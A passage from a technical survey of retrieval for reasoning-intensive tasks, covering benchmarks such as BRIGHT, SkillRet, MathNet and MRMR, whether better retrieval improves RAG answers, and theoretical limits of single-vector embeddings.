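A language model also wrote answers from the retrieved passages, and another graded them out of 100. The average grade rose only from 58.4 to 60.4.

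The theorem sets give better evidence that general-purpose retrievers miss links that have to be inferred. Chen and colleagues found these sets relatively clean, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found no passage shorter than five words in any of them. BGE-large still scores between 5.3 and 14.1 on them, even though each passage is a complete problem or theorem.

### Good passages that nobody marked

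A gold passage in the StackExchange sets comes from a page that somebody happened to link to. The annotators checked that the linked pages help, but they couldn't check every other passage in a collection of 50,000 or more against every question.

A useful passage that nobody marked counts as a mistake, which can lower nDCG@10 a lot when a question has few gold passages. Suppose only one passage is marked and the retriever ranks two equally helpful, unmarked ones above it. The score is 50, even though a user would be happy with all three. The highest score a perfect retriever could get on BRIGHT is therefore below 100, and nobody knows by how much.

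Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues measured one small part of this problem. Some gold passages have exact copies that the answer key doesn't mark as gold. When they marked these copies as gold too, average scores on the StackExchange sets rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The largest change, 1.4 points, was for ReasonEmbed-4B on Stack Overflow. Better retrievers gained more, presumably because they had found more of the unmarked copies. If the same holds for unmarked passages that are equally helpful but worded differently, BRIGHT underrates the best systems most.

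### Signs of tuning to the test

BRIGHT has no development set, so researchers who want to tune settings are tempted to use the test questions. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues left BM25's constants at their defaults for this reason, but they still reranked whichever candidate list had the highest test score. The published score for the retriever Reason-ModernColBERT used a maximum query length tuned separately for each of BRIGHT's question sets. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) re-evaluated that retriever with one length for all sets except Pony.

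More worryingly, ReasonEmbed-4B's lead over DIVER-Retriever-4B on BRIGHT disappears on R2MED, a medical test of 876 queries that also requires inference. ReasonEmbed leads by 37.1 to 28.9 on BRIGHT, but in the R2MED figures that Wei and colleagues collected, it trails by 41.2 to 42.9. This could mean that ReasonEmbed was tuned to BRIGHT, or that its training data suit forum questions better than descriptions of patients.

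Su and colleagues also tested whether a model might score well just because it had already processed the benchmark's text during training. They trained a retriever further on StackExchange text, and its score did not rise. Seeing more of the forums' subjects and style apparently did not teach it which passage helps with which question. The experiment does not address the risk that researchers choose instructions, training data or settings by their effect on the test score.

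### When the passage to be found is the answer

Unmarked good passages are less of a problem if each question has one correct answer for the retriever to find. Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed had built such a benchmark, *RAR-B*, from 17 existing datasets earlier in 2024. For each task, they pooled the answers to all the questions and used each question as a query. In the mathematics task, for example, the retriever has to find the right worked solution among 389,376.

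OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 90.1 on that task, probably because a worked solution repeats the names and numbers in its question, so a retriever can match the two without any mathematical reasoning. GritLM had the best average over all the tasks. It scored 44.4 on finding a way to achieve an everyday physical goal, but only 7.2 on questions about people's motives and reactions, whose answers are about four words long.

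This benchmark is further from practical retrieval than BRIGHT is, because the retriever has to pick out the solution itself. In RAG, a retriever only has to find something that helps the language model. Wei and colleagues consider the benchmark closer to a test of what a model can represent than to a document search.

Its most informative results come from a version in which the retriever ranks only the answer options for a single question. One task, WinoGrande, gives a sentence with a gap and two words that could fill it, both of which usually occur elsewhere in the sentence. Contriever, an older single-vector retriever, scored a respectable 47.1 when it searched the whole pool of answers, which it could do by finding the two words that also appear in the query. When it had to choose between those two words, it was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. The best single-vector retriever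 scored 55.3%. GritLM did better at choosing the right ending for a short story from four options, but it was still wrong almost half the time (52.2% correct, against 25% for guessing).

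## Can retrievers find the procedure, the analogous case or the quantitative pattern?

BRIGHT's twelve sets mix several retrieval needs, but newer tests each focus on one. Some require the retriever to find a procedure whose steps suit a new task, others a case or rule that fits new facts, and others a passage whose numbers imply the answer.

### The same steps with different objects

Language-model agents carry out tasks by issuing one command after another. Some keep records of finished tasks and search them for a suitable one when a new task arrives. For example, a record of cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet would help with cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer, because the steps are the same.

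*A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested this kind of search in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The collection contained 78 records, and half of the 36 queries involved objects that appear in none of them. GPT-5 rated how well each of the top five records suited the query, and records rated at least 6 out of 10 counted as relevant.

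The scores below are mean average precision (MAP), the mean of average precision over all queries. Each relevant record in a query's ranking gets a value, the share of results up to and including that record that are relevant, and the query's average precision is the mean of these values. A query with two relevant records, at ranks 1 and 3, has an average precision of (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

| What the retriever compares with the query | Familiar objects | New objects | Relative drop |
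|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42.5% |
| Embedding of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35.5% |
| Embedding of actions, task details and a summary | 0.844 | 0.592 | 29.9% |
| Embedding of the summary alone | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11.0% |

GPT-5 wrote the summaries without naming the objects, so a summary might read "find the item, find a heating appliance, heat the item". Of the four options, these summaries worked worst for familiar objects and best for new ones. In Krishnan's example of the failure, a retriever given a cleaning task returns procedures for heating or cooling. These share most of their steps with the right procedure (fetch something, take it somewhere, put it away) but heat or cool the object instead of cleaning it.

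Krishnan blames the embedding model's averaging of all word-piece vectors, which blurs the order of the steps. But none of the follow-up analyses tests this by reordering the steps, and cleaning and heating differ in wording as well as step order.

Part of the drop also comes from the collection, because queries about familiar objects consistently had many suitable records, while those about new objects had 2 to 15. Krishnan then ran 40 queries about new objects on a larger collection of 336 records, with at least 8 suitable records for each query. Embeddings of the actions together with the agent's observations reached a MAP of 0.79. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but unfamiliar objects evidently don't prevent retrieval when the collection has enough examples. The embedding model was also small, with 384 numbers per text. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's ratings only slightly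 more often than expected by chance.

### Finding a skill for an agent

Many agents now use skills, which are files of reusable instructions for a type of work. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) collected publicly available skills and had Claude Opus 4.6 write requests that would need one or more of them but didn't name them. The test has 4,392 requests and 6,006 skills.

Retrievers do much better here than on BRIGHT. BM25 scores an nDCG@10 of 51.7, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model scores 63.6 (compared with 14.0 on BRIGHT), and Microsoft's much smaller Harrier model scores 70.3, the highest of the general-purpose models. A likely reason is that the text of a skill usually includes its purpose, so a request on the same topic often needs that skill. The requests may also be easier than real ones, because Claude wrote them from the skills' names and descriptions. Kang and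 colleagues discarded requests that shared too many three-word sequences with the skill, but the remaining requests can still share the skill's topic.

Other tests with real skill files are also encouraging. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 searched 34,000 skills and found the right ones far more often with an embedding-based search tool than with a keyword tool. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing retrievers can reach high recall@10, although no conventional retriever is best on every dataset.

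Requests that need several skills are much harder for retrievers. The smallest Qwen3 embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, put the right skill in its top ten for 83.8% of the requests that needed only one. For requests that needed three, it found all three only 1.8% of the time. If it had found each skill independently 83.8% of the time, it would have found all three about 59% of the time (0.838³). The model represents the whole request with one embedding, which may be close to only one of the skills or to none. After training on similar requests, the same model found all three 42.1% of the time.

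Kang and colleagues also measured how much scores fall when good answers are left unlabeled, which nobody has fully measured on BRIGHT. They used GPT-5.5 to look for interchangeable skills and merged the duplicates, so that retrieving either one would count. In this collection, the change raised the scores of all 19 systems by 2.7 to 3.9 points without changing their ranking.

### Finding a method for a research problem

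A paper can supply the method for a research project on a different subject. *MIR* (Methodology Inspiration Retrieval; Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the problem and motivation, but not the method, from computational linguistics abstracts. The retriever then has to find the earlier papers that the project used or extended.

One proposal was to compress BERT without losing performance by letting the original and compact models interact more deeply. For this proposal, an ordinary retriever returned a paper on sentence compression, which shortens sentences by deleting words. Both are about compression, but their methods are unrelated. A more helpful paper explained how to train a small model using information from a large model's hidden layers.

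Training on citations labelled by purpose raised recall@3 by 5.4 points. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the trained retriever in *HyBIRD* and measured a recall@3 of 61.0%. That is a good result, but the collection has only about 4,700 papers, and the labels assume that authors use or extend the papers that inspire them.

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 207 recent computer science papers. Each paper's lead author checked descriptions of the questions they had at the start of the project, then marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. For questions about a project's central problem, fewer than half of the marked papers had the citation label "uses" or "extends".

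This produced 894 queries and a collection of 190,896 papers. The table shows recall@20 for the central questions and for narrower questions about the project from the perspective of a particular subfield.

| Retriever | Central questions | Narrower questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23% | 26% |
| ReasonEmbed | 33% | 40% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3 embedding model (4B) | 39% | 44% |
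| Qwen3 embedding model (8B) | 37% | 51% |

ReasonEmbed beats the general-purpose models by a wide margin on BRIGHT but trails them here. This fits the earlier suspicion that its training suits BRIGHT's questions in particular.

The 51% for the larger Qwen3 model is probably slightly too high. Kim and colleagues used that model and BM25 to suggest papers that the finished projects had not cited, and authors could mark these as helpful. Such papers make up 43.6% of the gold papers for narrower questions but only 4.5% for central ones, and the larger Qwen3 model has no lead on the central questions.

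The papers that authors rejected were at least as similar to the query as the ones they credited, in both shared words and cosine similarity. This suggests that, among papers on roughly the right topic, similarity can't separate the helpful ones from the rest. It doesn't show that similarity is useless, because the authors only judged papers that the project had cited or that a search had already ranked highly.

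No retriever could be expected to reach 100%, since inspiration is partly a matter of opinion. In a preliminary check on a single paper, coauthors each marked about seven papers per question, and their selections included only 43–60% of the first author's choices.

### The same mathematics in other words

Two mathematical problems can be equivalent even though they look different. For example, "Find the largest value of xy if x + y = 10" is the same problem as finding the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, because two adjacent sides must add up to 10. "Find the smallest value of xy if x − y = 10" shares almost all of the first problem's words and symbols but is a different problem.

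*MathNet* (2026) includes a retrieval test, MathNet-Retrieve, with 15,000 query problems. The retriever has to find problems equivalent to each query among 117,088 candidates, a mix of original problems and synthetic variants. The strongest models had a recall@1 of only about 5%, but Google's Gemini-embedding-001 had a recall@5 of 68.9% and a recall@10 of 83.8%.

If each query has one equivalent problem, that problem is at ranks 2 to 5 for roughly 64% of the queries. Another problem nearly always ranks first, presumably one that looks more like the query. *MathNet* concludes that general-purpose embedding models fail to capture the deep structure that makes problems equivalent. For most problems, the jump in recall supports a milder conclusion, that the retriever finds the right neighbourhood but orders the problems within it badly. A language model given ten passages would usually get the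 equivalent problem, along with several lookalikes it would have to rule out. Hard problems are an exception, because no retriever reliably finds their equivalents even further down the ranking.

*Does My Embedding Reflect That $A = B$?* (2026) reports that contrastive training on mathematics improved the average rank of the equivalent statement from 16.1 to 9.7, so fewer lookalikes ranked ahead of it. The paper also tests whether a retriever can match a statement in ordinary mathematical English with its counterpart in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did this well without the contrastive training, with recall of 59.5% at the strictest cutoff and 94.1% at the loosest. Lean statements often contain the English names of mathematical concepts, which probably helps.

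A premise, a known result that a proof will use, is harder in principle to find because it doesn't have to restate any part of what it helps to prove. The standard proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that a whole number is even if its square is even, which mentions neither roots nor irrational numbers. Ju and Dong's MIRB, a collection of mathematical retrieval tests with 39,029 queries, includes premise retrieval and tasks such as finding duplicate questions on the forum MathOverflow. One of the models trained for *Does My Embedding Reflect That $A = B$?* came first on MIRB's search of Lean's mathematical library, a task that closely matches its training.

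### Facts and the rule that governs them

Lawyers and doctors often start with the facts of a case and look for the rule or diagnosis that fits. A tenant might write that the landlord changed the locks after a missed rent payment. The governing statute may forbid a landlord to "recover possession without judicial process", which contains neither "locks" nor "rent". A semantic-similarity retriever could easily rank a section on who must pay for broken locks above it.

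A legal benchmark by Zheng and colleagues contains 9,863 human-curated queries. According to Wei and colleagues, both of its tasks, Bar Exam QA and Housing Statute QA, require the retriever to connect a factual scenario with the law that governs it.

*MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,435 queries that combine text and images, measured how much harder it is to find a rule than to find background knowledge. The same model, Ops-MM-Embedding, scored 67.4 at finding web pages that help answer an expert question, 37.4 at finding the theorem for a calculation, and 36.6 at finding the statement or rule that a case contradicts.

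The size of the collections can't explain these differences. The web pages come from a collection of 26,223 documents and the theorems from one of 14,257, while the contradiction tasks have at most 796 candidates. In one of those tasks, the retriever is given a description of a traffic situation and has to find the driving-handbook rule it breaks. A passage describing the same manoeuvre done correctly may be just as similar to the query as the rule itself. The low scores also partly reflect this model's limits. The best system on the whole benchmark was a text-only Qwen3 embedding model that received written descriptions of the images. It scored 54.1, 6.0 points more than Ops-MM-Embedding, and the researchers attribute the gap mainly to Ops-MM-Embedding's limited reasoning.

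Scores are somewhat better in medicine. On R2MED, which requires linking a patient's symptoms to plausible diagnoses and treatments, DIVER-Retriever-4B and ReasonEmbed-4B both score higher than they do on BRIGHT. Medical texts usually list a disease's symptoms next to its name, so a query about symptoms may share more vocabulary with the right passage than a legal question shares with a statute.

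### Numbers that the passage only implies

Retrievers can use numbers well as labels. The best retriever in RAR-B probably did this to match mathematics problems with their worked solutions. Finding a passage is a different task when the solver has to calculate with its numbers, for example to convert units, apply a percentage or count days.

Suppose someone searches a team's March messages to find out who was travelling on the 14th. One message reads "Off to Lisbon on the 10th, back in a week", so its writer was away that day. Another reads "Can we move the 14 March meeting?" BM25 ranks the meeting message higher because it contains the date. An embedding may place the Lisbon message closer to the query because both are about travel. But a message from someone who left for Lisbon on the 20th would be about equally close, even though that person had not yet left on the 14th.

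ImpliRet, a benchmark by Taghavi and colleagues, has 9,000 queries and includes arithmetic and reasoning about time in everyday conversations. Wei and colleagues caution that benchmarks generated by a language model, as this one is, can contain hallucinations and often get limited checking.

Embeddings capture the size of a number poorly, partly because the network receives the number as one or more word pieces, often short groups of digits. "1,600" differs from "1,599" in three of its four digits, though the values are almost equal, and has nearly the same digits as "16,000", which is ten times as large. Units add to the problem, since the text "5 kilometres" looks more like "5 kilograms" than "3.1 miles", which is about the same distance.

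A large language model can learn what these digits mean, and many such models do arithmetic well. But contrastive training does little to keep that information in the embedding. For example, consider a query about a bag that costs $1,600, where the gold passage has a cosine of 0.8 and the temperature is 0.1. If the only negative is a passage about something else, with a cosine of 0.2, the InfoNCE loss is about 0.002. The topic already separates the two passages, so representing the price would barely reduce the loss. If the negative is a passage about the same bag at $2,600, with a cosine of 0.79, the loss is about 0.64, and the network can reduce it only by representing the price. Ordinary training data contain few such pairs, because most negatives come from unrelated questions.

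Similarity search also has difficulty with numerical conditions such as "under $500". An embedding model could in principle arrange prices along a scale, so that the query lies closer to cheap products than to expensive ones. But $480 and $520 would be close together on that scale, and other differences between the passages could outweigh the small gap. A $520 laptop whose description otherwise matches the query well could then outrank a $480 laptop whose description matches less well. The similarity score turns the user's strict condition into a mild preference. A database with a price column can apply the condition exactly, if someone has extracted the prices from the text.

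### Which need is hardest?

The table shows results for embedding retrievers that were not trained on the task they were tested on. The last two rows are for Ops-MM-Embedding, which was not the best system on its benchmark, so they may understate what current retrievers can do.

| What the retriever has to find | Candidates | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household procedure for new objects | 336 | MAP 0.79 | Krishnan |
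| Skill for an agent | 6,006 | nDCG@10 70.3 | Kang and colleagues |
| Paper that helps with a central research question | 190,896 | recall@20 39% | Kim and colleagues |
| Equivalent mathematics problem | 117,088 | recall@1 about 5%, recall@10 83.8% | *MathNet* |
| Theorem for an illustrated calculation | 14,257 | 37.4 (Ops-MM-Embedding) | Zhang and colleagues' MRMR |
| Statement or rule that a case contradicts | 796 or fewer | 36.6 (Ops-MM-Embedding) | Zhang and colleagues' MRMR |

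These results don't allow a ranking of the three needs, because the measures and collection sizes differ and none of the benchmarks tests the same retrievers on procedures, analogous cases and implied quantities. Results also vary widely within a need. A retriever can find most agent skills but miss more than half of the papers that would help a research project, although both tasks are searches for a procedure.

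Whether a retriever finds the useful passage seems to depend more on the passage's wording than on whether it is a procedure, an analogous case or a quantitative pattern. Retrievers do well when a passage states its purpose in terms the query is likely to use, as skill files do and medical texts probably do. They do badly when the passage comes from another field or states a rule in abstract language, and when the collection contains many similar passages that differ from the right one in a single important detail.

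Implied quantities are plausibly the hardest of the three for a single-vector retriever to find. A passage on a method has a limited number of uses that an embedding could reflect, whereas a few prices or dates allow many more calculations. A test would have to run the same retrievers on one collection for procedures, analogous cases and implied quantities, with a similar number of passages per query that look relevant but aren't.

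## Does better retrieval give better answers on reasoning tasks?

Low retrieval scores matter only if they make the answers worse. A language model may already know the method that the retriever failed to find, or it may receive the right passage and still answer wrongly. To separate these cases, researchers compare a model's answers without passages, with retrieved passages and with gold passages. If gold passages help much more than retrieved ones, the retriever is the problem, but if the model still fails with gold passages, a better retriever won't help.

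### An early attempt to divide the blame

In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) gave each question its own pool of up to 25 short statements instead of a large collection. The answer required up to 12 of them, and the rest were distractors. For example, working out what type of body Phobos is requires combining "Phobos orbits Mars", "Mars is a kind of planet" and "Moons orbit planets". Only the first mentions Phobos, so a retriever may rank a useless statement about how Phobos got its name above the other two.

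The retrievers did badly even with so few candidates. Each one picked exactly as many statements as the answer required. Contriever did best, but only 47% of its picks were right. For the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained, about 15% were right.

BehnamGhader and colleagues examined 340 questions that Flan-T5, a small Google language model, had answered using statements retrieved by Contriever. Contriever had missed at least one necessary statement for nearly 85% of the questions, and Flan-T5 got 19% of those right. It got 34% right when Contriever had retrieved every necessary statement. The researchers conclude that the retriever was more responsible for the failures than the language model.

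The same figures also suggest that the language model often failed. The pair answered about 21% of all the questions correctly. If a perfect retriever had raised that to 34%, two thirds of the answers would still have been wrong. The gain might have been even smaller, because the questions for which Contriever found everything were probably easier, for example because they required fewer statements. However, the scoring was harsh, since it counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer. In a check of 50 Flan-T5 answers, 32% were correct but scored low.

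Language models account for a smaller share of the errors as they get larger. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 51.8 when it had to combine statements and 59.7 when it received a single sentence containing the answer.

### What gold passages add

Su and colleagues ran the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on BRIGHT's seven StackExchange sets. Its answers averaged 77.7 out of 100 without passages, 79.6 with passages from the best retriever they tested (gte-Qwen1.5-7B), and 81.8 with the gold passages. So a retriever with an nDCG@10 of only 22.8 on these sets produced almost half the gain that the gold passages did. Gold passages helped most in psychology (from 74.5 to 82.4) and programming (from 81.8 to 87.9), and least in robotics (from 76.7 to 78.5).

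Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded these answers by estimating how much of a reference answer's content each one covered. This could overstate or understate the benefit of the gold passages. Forum answers link to these passages, so a model that reads them will probably make the same points as a reference answer from the forum, even if a different answer would have been just as good. But a model grading its own work may also be lenient towards answers it wrote from memory, which would hide some of the benefit.

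A second experiment used GPT-4o on the mathematical sets and added a control, a document drawn at random from the collection. Each score is an average over five runs, and most scores varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

| Set | No passages | Random | Retrieved | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA, similar questions | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.3 |
| TheoremQA, theorems | 82.1 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
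| AoPS (competition mathematics) | 36.6 | 37.4 | 36.1 | 37.2 |

The retriever is the weak point on the theorem set. The right theorem adds 7.6 points, while retrieved theorems add no more than random ones.

GPT-4o fails on almost two thirds of competition problems, and giving it the gold passages makes no measurable difference, so even a perfect retriever would not have helped. This is probably because a gold passage only shares a technique with the question, and the model still has to work out how to apply it, which is often the hard part.

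### A better retriever or a better collection?

Multiple-choice exams avoid the grading problem because each question has one correct option. Shao and colleagues tested ReasonIR-8B, their retriever trained on synthetic hard questions, on two such exams, MMLU and GPQA. MMLU covers 57 subjects from school to professional level. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that non-experts find difficult even with web access.

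Compared with the same language models without retrieval, the reported scores rose from 71.1 to 75.6 on MMLU, a relative gain of 6.4%, and from 31.3 to 38.4 on GPQA, a relative gain of 22.6%. The GPQA scores are consistent with the exam's 198-question version, in which case the gain would be 14 questions. The language models were small, with eight billion parameters for MMLU and seven billion for GPQA, so they had a lot to gain from retrieved text.

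The MMLU figure comes from searches with rewritten questions, and the GPQA figure comes from searches with the original ones. The table uses the original questions throughout, which makes the retrievers easier to compare.

| Retriever | BRIGHT (nDCG@10) | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.1 | 31.3 |
| Contriever | 11.1 | 72.0 | 36.4 |
| GritLM-7B | 20.9 | 74.1 | 32.3 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 | 75.0 | 38.4 |

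On MMLU, a retriever with a higher BRIGHT score also leads to better answers. On GPQA, Contriever leads to better answers than GritLM-7B, even though it scores about half as high on BRIGHT. The difference is only about eight questions, so it may be chance, but a few more points on a retrieval benchmark may not improve answers.

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) changed the collection instead. Earlier tests often used only Wikipedia, which contains few worked problems or textbook explanations. Their collection, CompactDS, combines filtered web pages with Wikipedia, books, educational texts, mathematics, academic papers, code and forum discussions. It has 639 million documents, split into 1.9 billion passages.

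Full embeddings for that many passages would need more than five terabytes of memory. CompactDS therefore uses Contriever with compressed embeddings to find up to 1,000 candidates, then reranks them with full embeddings from GritLM-7B. The table shows how each change affected the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta language model, on MMLU, the harder MMLU Pro, school and law-school admission tests, GPQA, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

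| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No passages | 48.3 |
| 3 passages from Wikipedia | 49.0 |
| 3 passages from the mathematics sources | 51.6 |
| 3 passages from all sources | 52.2 |
| The same, with the second ranking | 54.1 |
| 10 passages from all sources, with the second ranking | 55.1 |

Searching all sources instead of Wikipedia added 3.2 points and the second ranking added 1.9, so coverage mattered at least as much as ranking in this experiment. The mathematics sources alone did nearly as well on average as the full mix, but no single source suited every exam. The mathematics sources raised the MATH score from 46.9 to 52.7, while educational texts lowered it slightly. On MMLU Pro, educational texts were the best single source, raising the score from 39.8 to 47.4.

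Lyu and colleagues also estimated how much a better ranking could add. From the first 100 passages for each question, they selected the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. This raised the average on the two MMLU exams and the admission tests to 71.2, compared with 63.0 for their best real system and 55.0 without passages. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.1 without passages. The estimate is too high because using the correct answer to select passages also picks a few that push the model towards it by luck. Still, the first 100 results evidently often include useful passages that are not ranked at the top.

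CompactDS also did better than Google Search, which produced an average score of 51.3. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers filtered Google's results more strictly to remove copies of the exam questions. They deleted any Google paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, but deleted CompactDS paragraphs only if the overlap was large. The stricter filtering explains only part of the gap, because even before filtering, Google reached 46.4 on MMLU Pro, compared with 53.1 for CompactDS.

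### Does a worked example have to match the problem?

Finding analogous examples is wasted effort if unrelated ones help as much. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested this without a retriever by asking GPT-3.5 to write a few example problems with solutions before solving the actual question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 71.5 after writing relevant examples and 75.3 after writing biology examples, such as how photosynthesis works. On MATH, it scored 33.3 with relevant examples and 36.3 with random mathematics problems. Relevant examples were better on average only on a set of logic, time and sorting tasks, where the model scored 63.2 with them and 61.7 with biology examples.

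Wrong solutions in the examples mostly explain this result. Problems similar to a hard question tend to be hard too, and GPT-3.5 solved only 62% of its relevant examples correctly, compared with 86% of its random mathematics examples. When Qin and colleagues replaced the solutions with ones from GPT-4, relevant examples gave better results than random ones on MATH (44.4 versus 40.0). On the easier GSM8K, there was still no real difference (75.2 versus 75.6).

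So a matching example can help if it is correct and the task is hard enough. Retrieved examples have an advantage over ones the model writes itself, because they can come from a collection of solutions that experts have checked. They can also supply a method that the model is unlikely to produce on its own.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tested solved examples that nearly match the problem. It altered problems from MATH and gave models either the original problem with its solution or a random solved problem from the same category. All twelve models did better with the original. When the original method still worked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.2 with the original and 62.4 with a random example. When the alteration made that method fail, the scores were 49.5 and 40.9. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gained much less from the original when its method still worked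 (95.0 against 92.8), presumably because it could work out most of these methods itself.

A retriever will rarely find a near-copy of a new problem. *MathNet* includes a more realistic test. Experts paired 35 olympiad problems with others that share a lemma or an argument. In one pair, the first problem asks for a proof that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers above 1 can't equal a product of 4,028, and the second compares a product of a billion consecutive numbers with a product of two million. Seven models from 2025 attempted each problem on its own, with a solved problem that Gemini-embedding-001 had retrieved, and with the one the experts had paired with it.

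Averaged over the seven models, human graders gave scores of 61.9% with no example, 66.5% with the example the embedding model retrieved and 67.3% with the one experts chose. By this measure, the retrieved example provided most of the benefit of the experts' choice. Language-model graders gave 62.2%, 60.5% and 65.4%, which would mean that retrieved examples slightly lowered scores. With only 35 problems, the standard error for a single model is as high as 8 points. The experts' examples scored highest with both kinds of grader, but the experiment can't establish whether retrieved examples help.

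### What stronger models still gain

Retrieval helped less when Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. CompactDS raised its average score by 2.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the eight-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score still rose from 57.8 to 65.4 on MMLU Pro and from 72.3 to 77.0 on MATH, but it fell in all three sciences on GPQA. In physics, the larger model scored 64.2 without retrieval, and the smaller one 26.7.

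A model's strength isn't the only factor in how much retrieval helps, though. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gained 5 points on the 198-question version of GPQA, from 58.1 to 63.1, and about 2 points on 500 MATH problems.

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test with newer models in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. They argue that retrieval has disappointed on reasoning tasks because systems search the wrong kind of text. They instead searched a collection of thinking traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Gemini-2-thinking produced these traces for 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. A small single-vector retriever then picked three segments for each new question.

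The table shows GPT-5's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Passages | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 83.8 | 57.4 |
| Random | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.4 |
| CompactDS | 88.3 | 82.8 | 60.9 |
| Wikipedia | 90.0 | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| Thinking traces | 91.7 | 84.8 | 60.9 |

Thinking traces and Wikipedia both help GPT-5 on all three tests, and their results differ by at most 2 points. The 5-point gain on AIME amounts to three of the test's 60 problems, and code from GitHub produced the same gain. For a model this strong, it is hard to tell a real benefit from noise.

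The evidence for traces comes from weaker models. With traces, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 53.3 to 80.0 on AIME. None of the general collections took it above 60.0, and the Wikipedia collection that helped GPT-5 lowered Gemini's score to 41.7. Part of the gain from traces may come from using fewer tokens. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited answers to about 16,000 tokens, and in the example they describe, all eight of the model's unaided attempts stopped before reaching an answer. A retrieved outline of the method could help a model finish within the limit, even if it would eventually have found the method itself.

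The quality of the traces matters as well as the choice of problem. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, produced the traces for the same 59,000 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.0 on AIME, worse than with no passages. The random passages in this study came from the general collections, so comparing against them doesn't show whether an unrelated trace would have helped as much as a matching one.

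*ThinkRetrieve* (2026) also reports that retrieved reasoning helps models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The retrieved text counts toward the same 22,528-token limit as the model's own thinking, so extra computation can't explain the gains. Accuracy held steady or rose as the limit increased, and the paper concludes that models make better use of additional thinking with retrieved reasoning than with self-reflection alone.

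The remaining clear gains from retrieval are for small and mid-sized models on broad exams and mathematics problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 52 of the 60 AIME problems without retrieval, and newer models have even less room to improve. But all of these tests draw on public knowledge, much of which was probably in the models' training data. A company's internal procedures or a court decision from last week won't be in that data, so retrieval could help far more with questions about them, even for the strongest models.

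## Is the limit in the vectors or in what retrievers learn?

How much single-vector retrievers can still improve depends on why they fail. An embedding has perhaps a thousand numbers, which may be too few to place every question closest to exactly the passages it needs. Training couldn't fix that, so retrieval for reasoning tasks would need a different design. It's also possible that suitable vectors exist but the network doesn't learn to produce them, in which case better training could help a lot.

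### How many sets of passages can a query pick out?

A single-vector retriever embeds the passages in advance, so the query's vector alone determines which k passages rank highest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per embedding) the vectors need for every possible set of k passages to be the top k for some query vector.

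The 2026 version of their paper adds a margin, γ. All vectors have length 1, and every passage in the wanted set has to score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. Without such a gap, a slight change in wording or a rounding error could change the results. For n passages and d dimensions, the theorem is

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or equivalently d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n.

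The proof starts with two different sets, A and B, and the query vectors that retrieve them. Some passage i belongs only to A, and some passage j only to B. The query vector for A scores i at least 2γ above j, while the one for B scores j at least 2γ above i, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many query vectors.

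With 100 passages, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. For a margin of 0.1, d dimensions have room for at most (1 + 1/0.1)^d = 11^d query vectors. That is 1,331 in three dimensions, which is too few, and 14,641 in four, so the embeddings need at least four dimensions.

The theorem gives only a minimum, so four dimensions may not be enough. To find out how many are needed in practice, Weller and colleagues left out language and adjusted the query and passage vectors directly to fit the correct answers, using the InfoNCE loss. For 100 passages, this took more than 18 dimensions. From a curve fitted to such results, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 4 million passages, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs from about 250 million, far fewer passages than a web search engine covers. Real retrievers should do worse, because they have to compute the vectors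 from text and handle questions that were not in their training data.

### A simple task that embeddings fail

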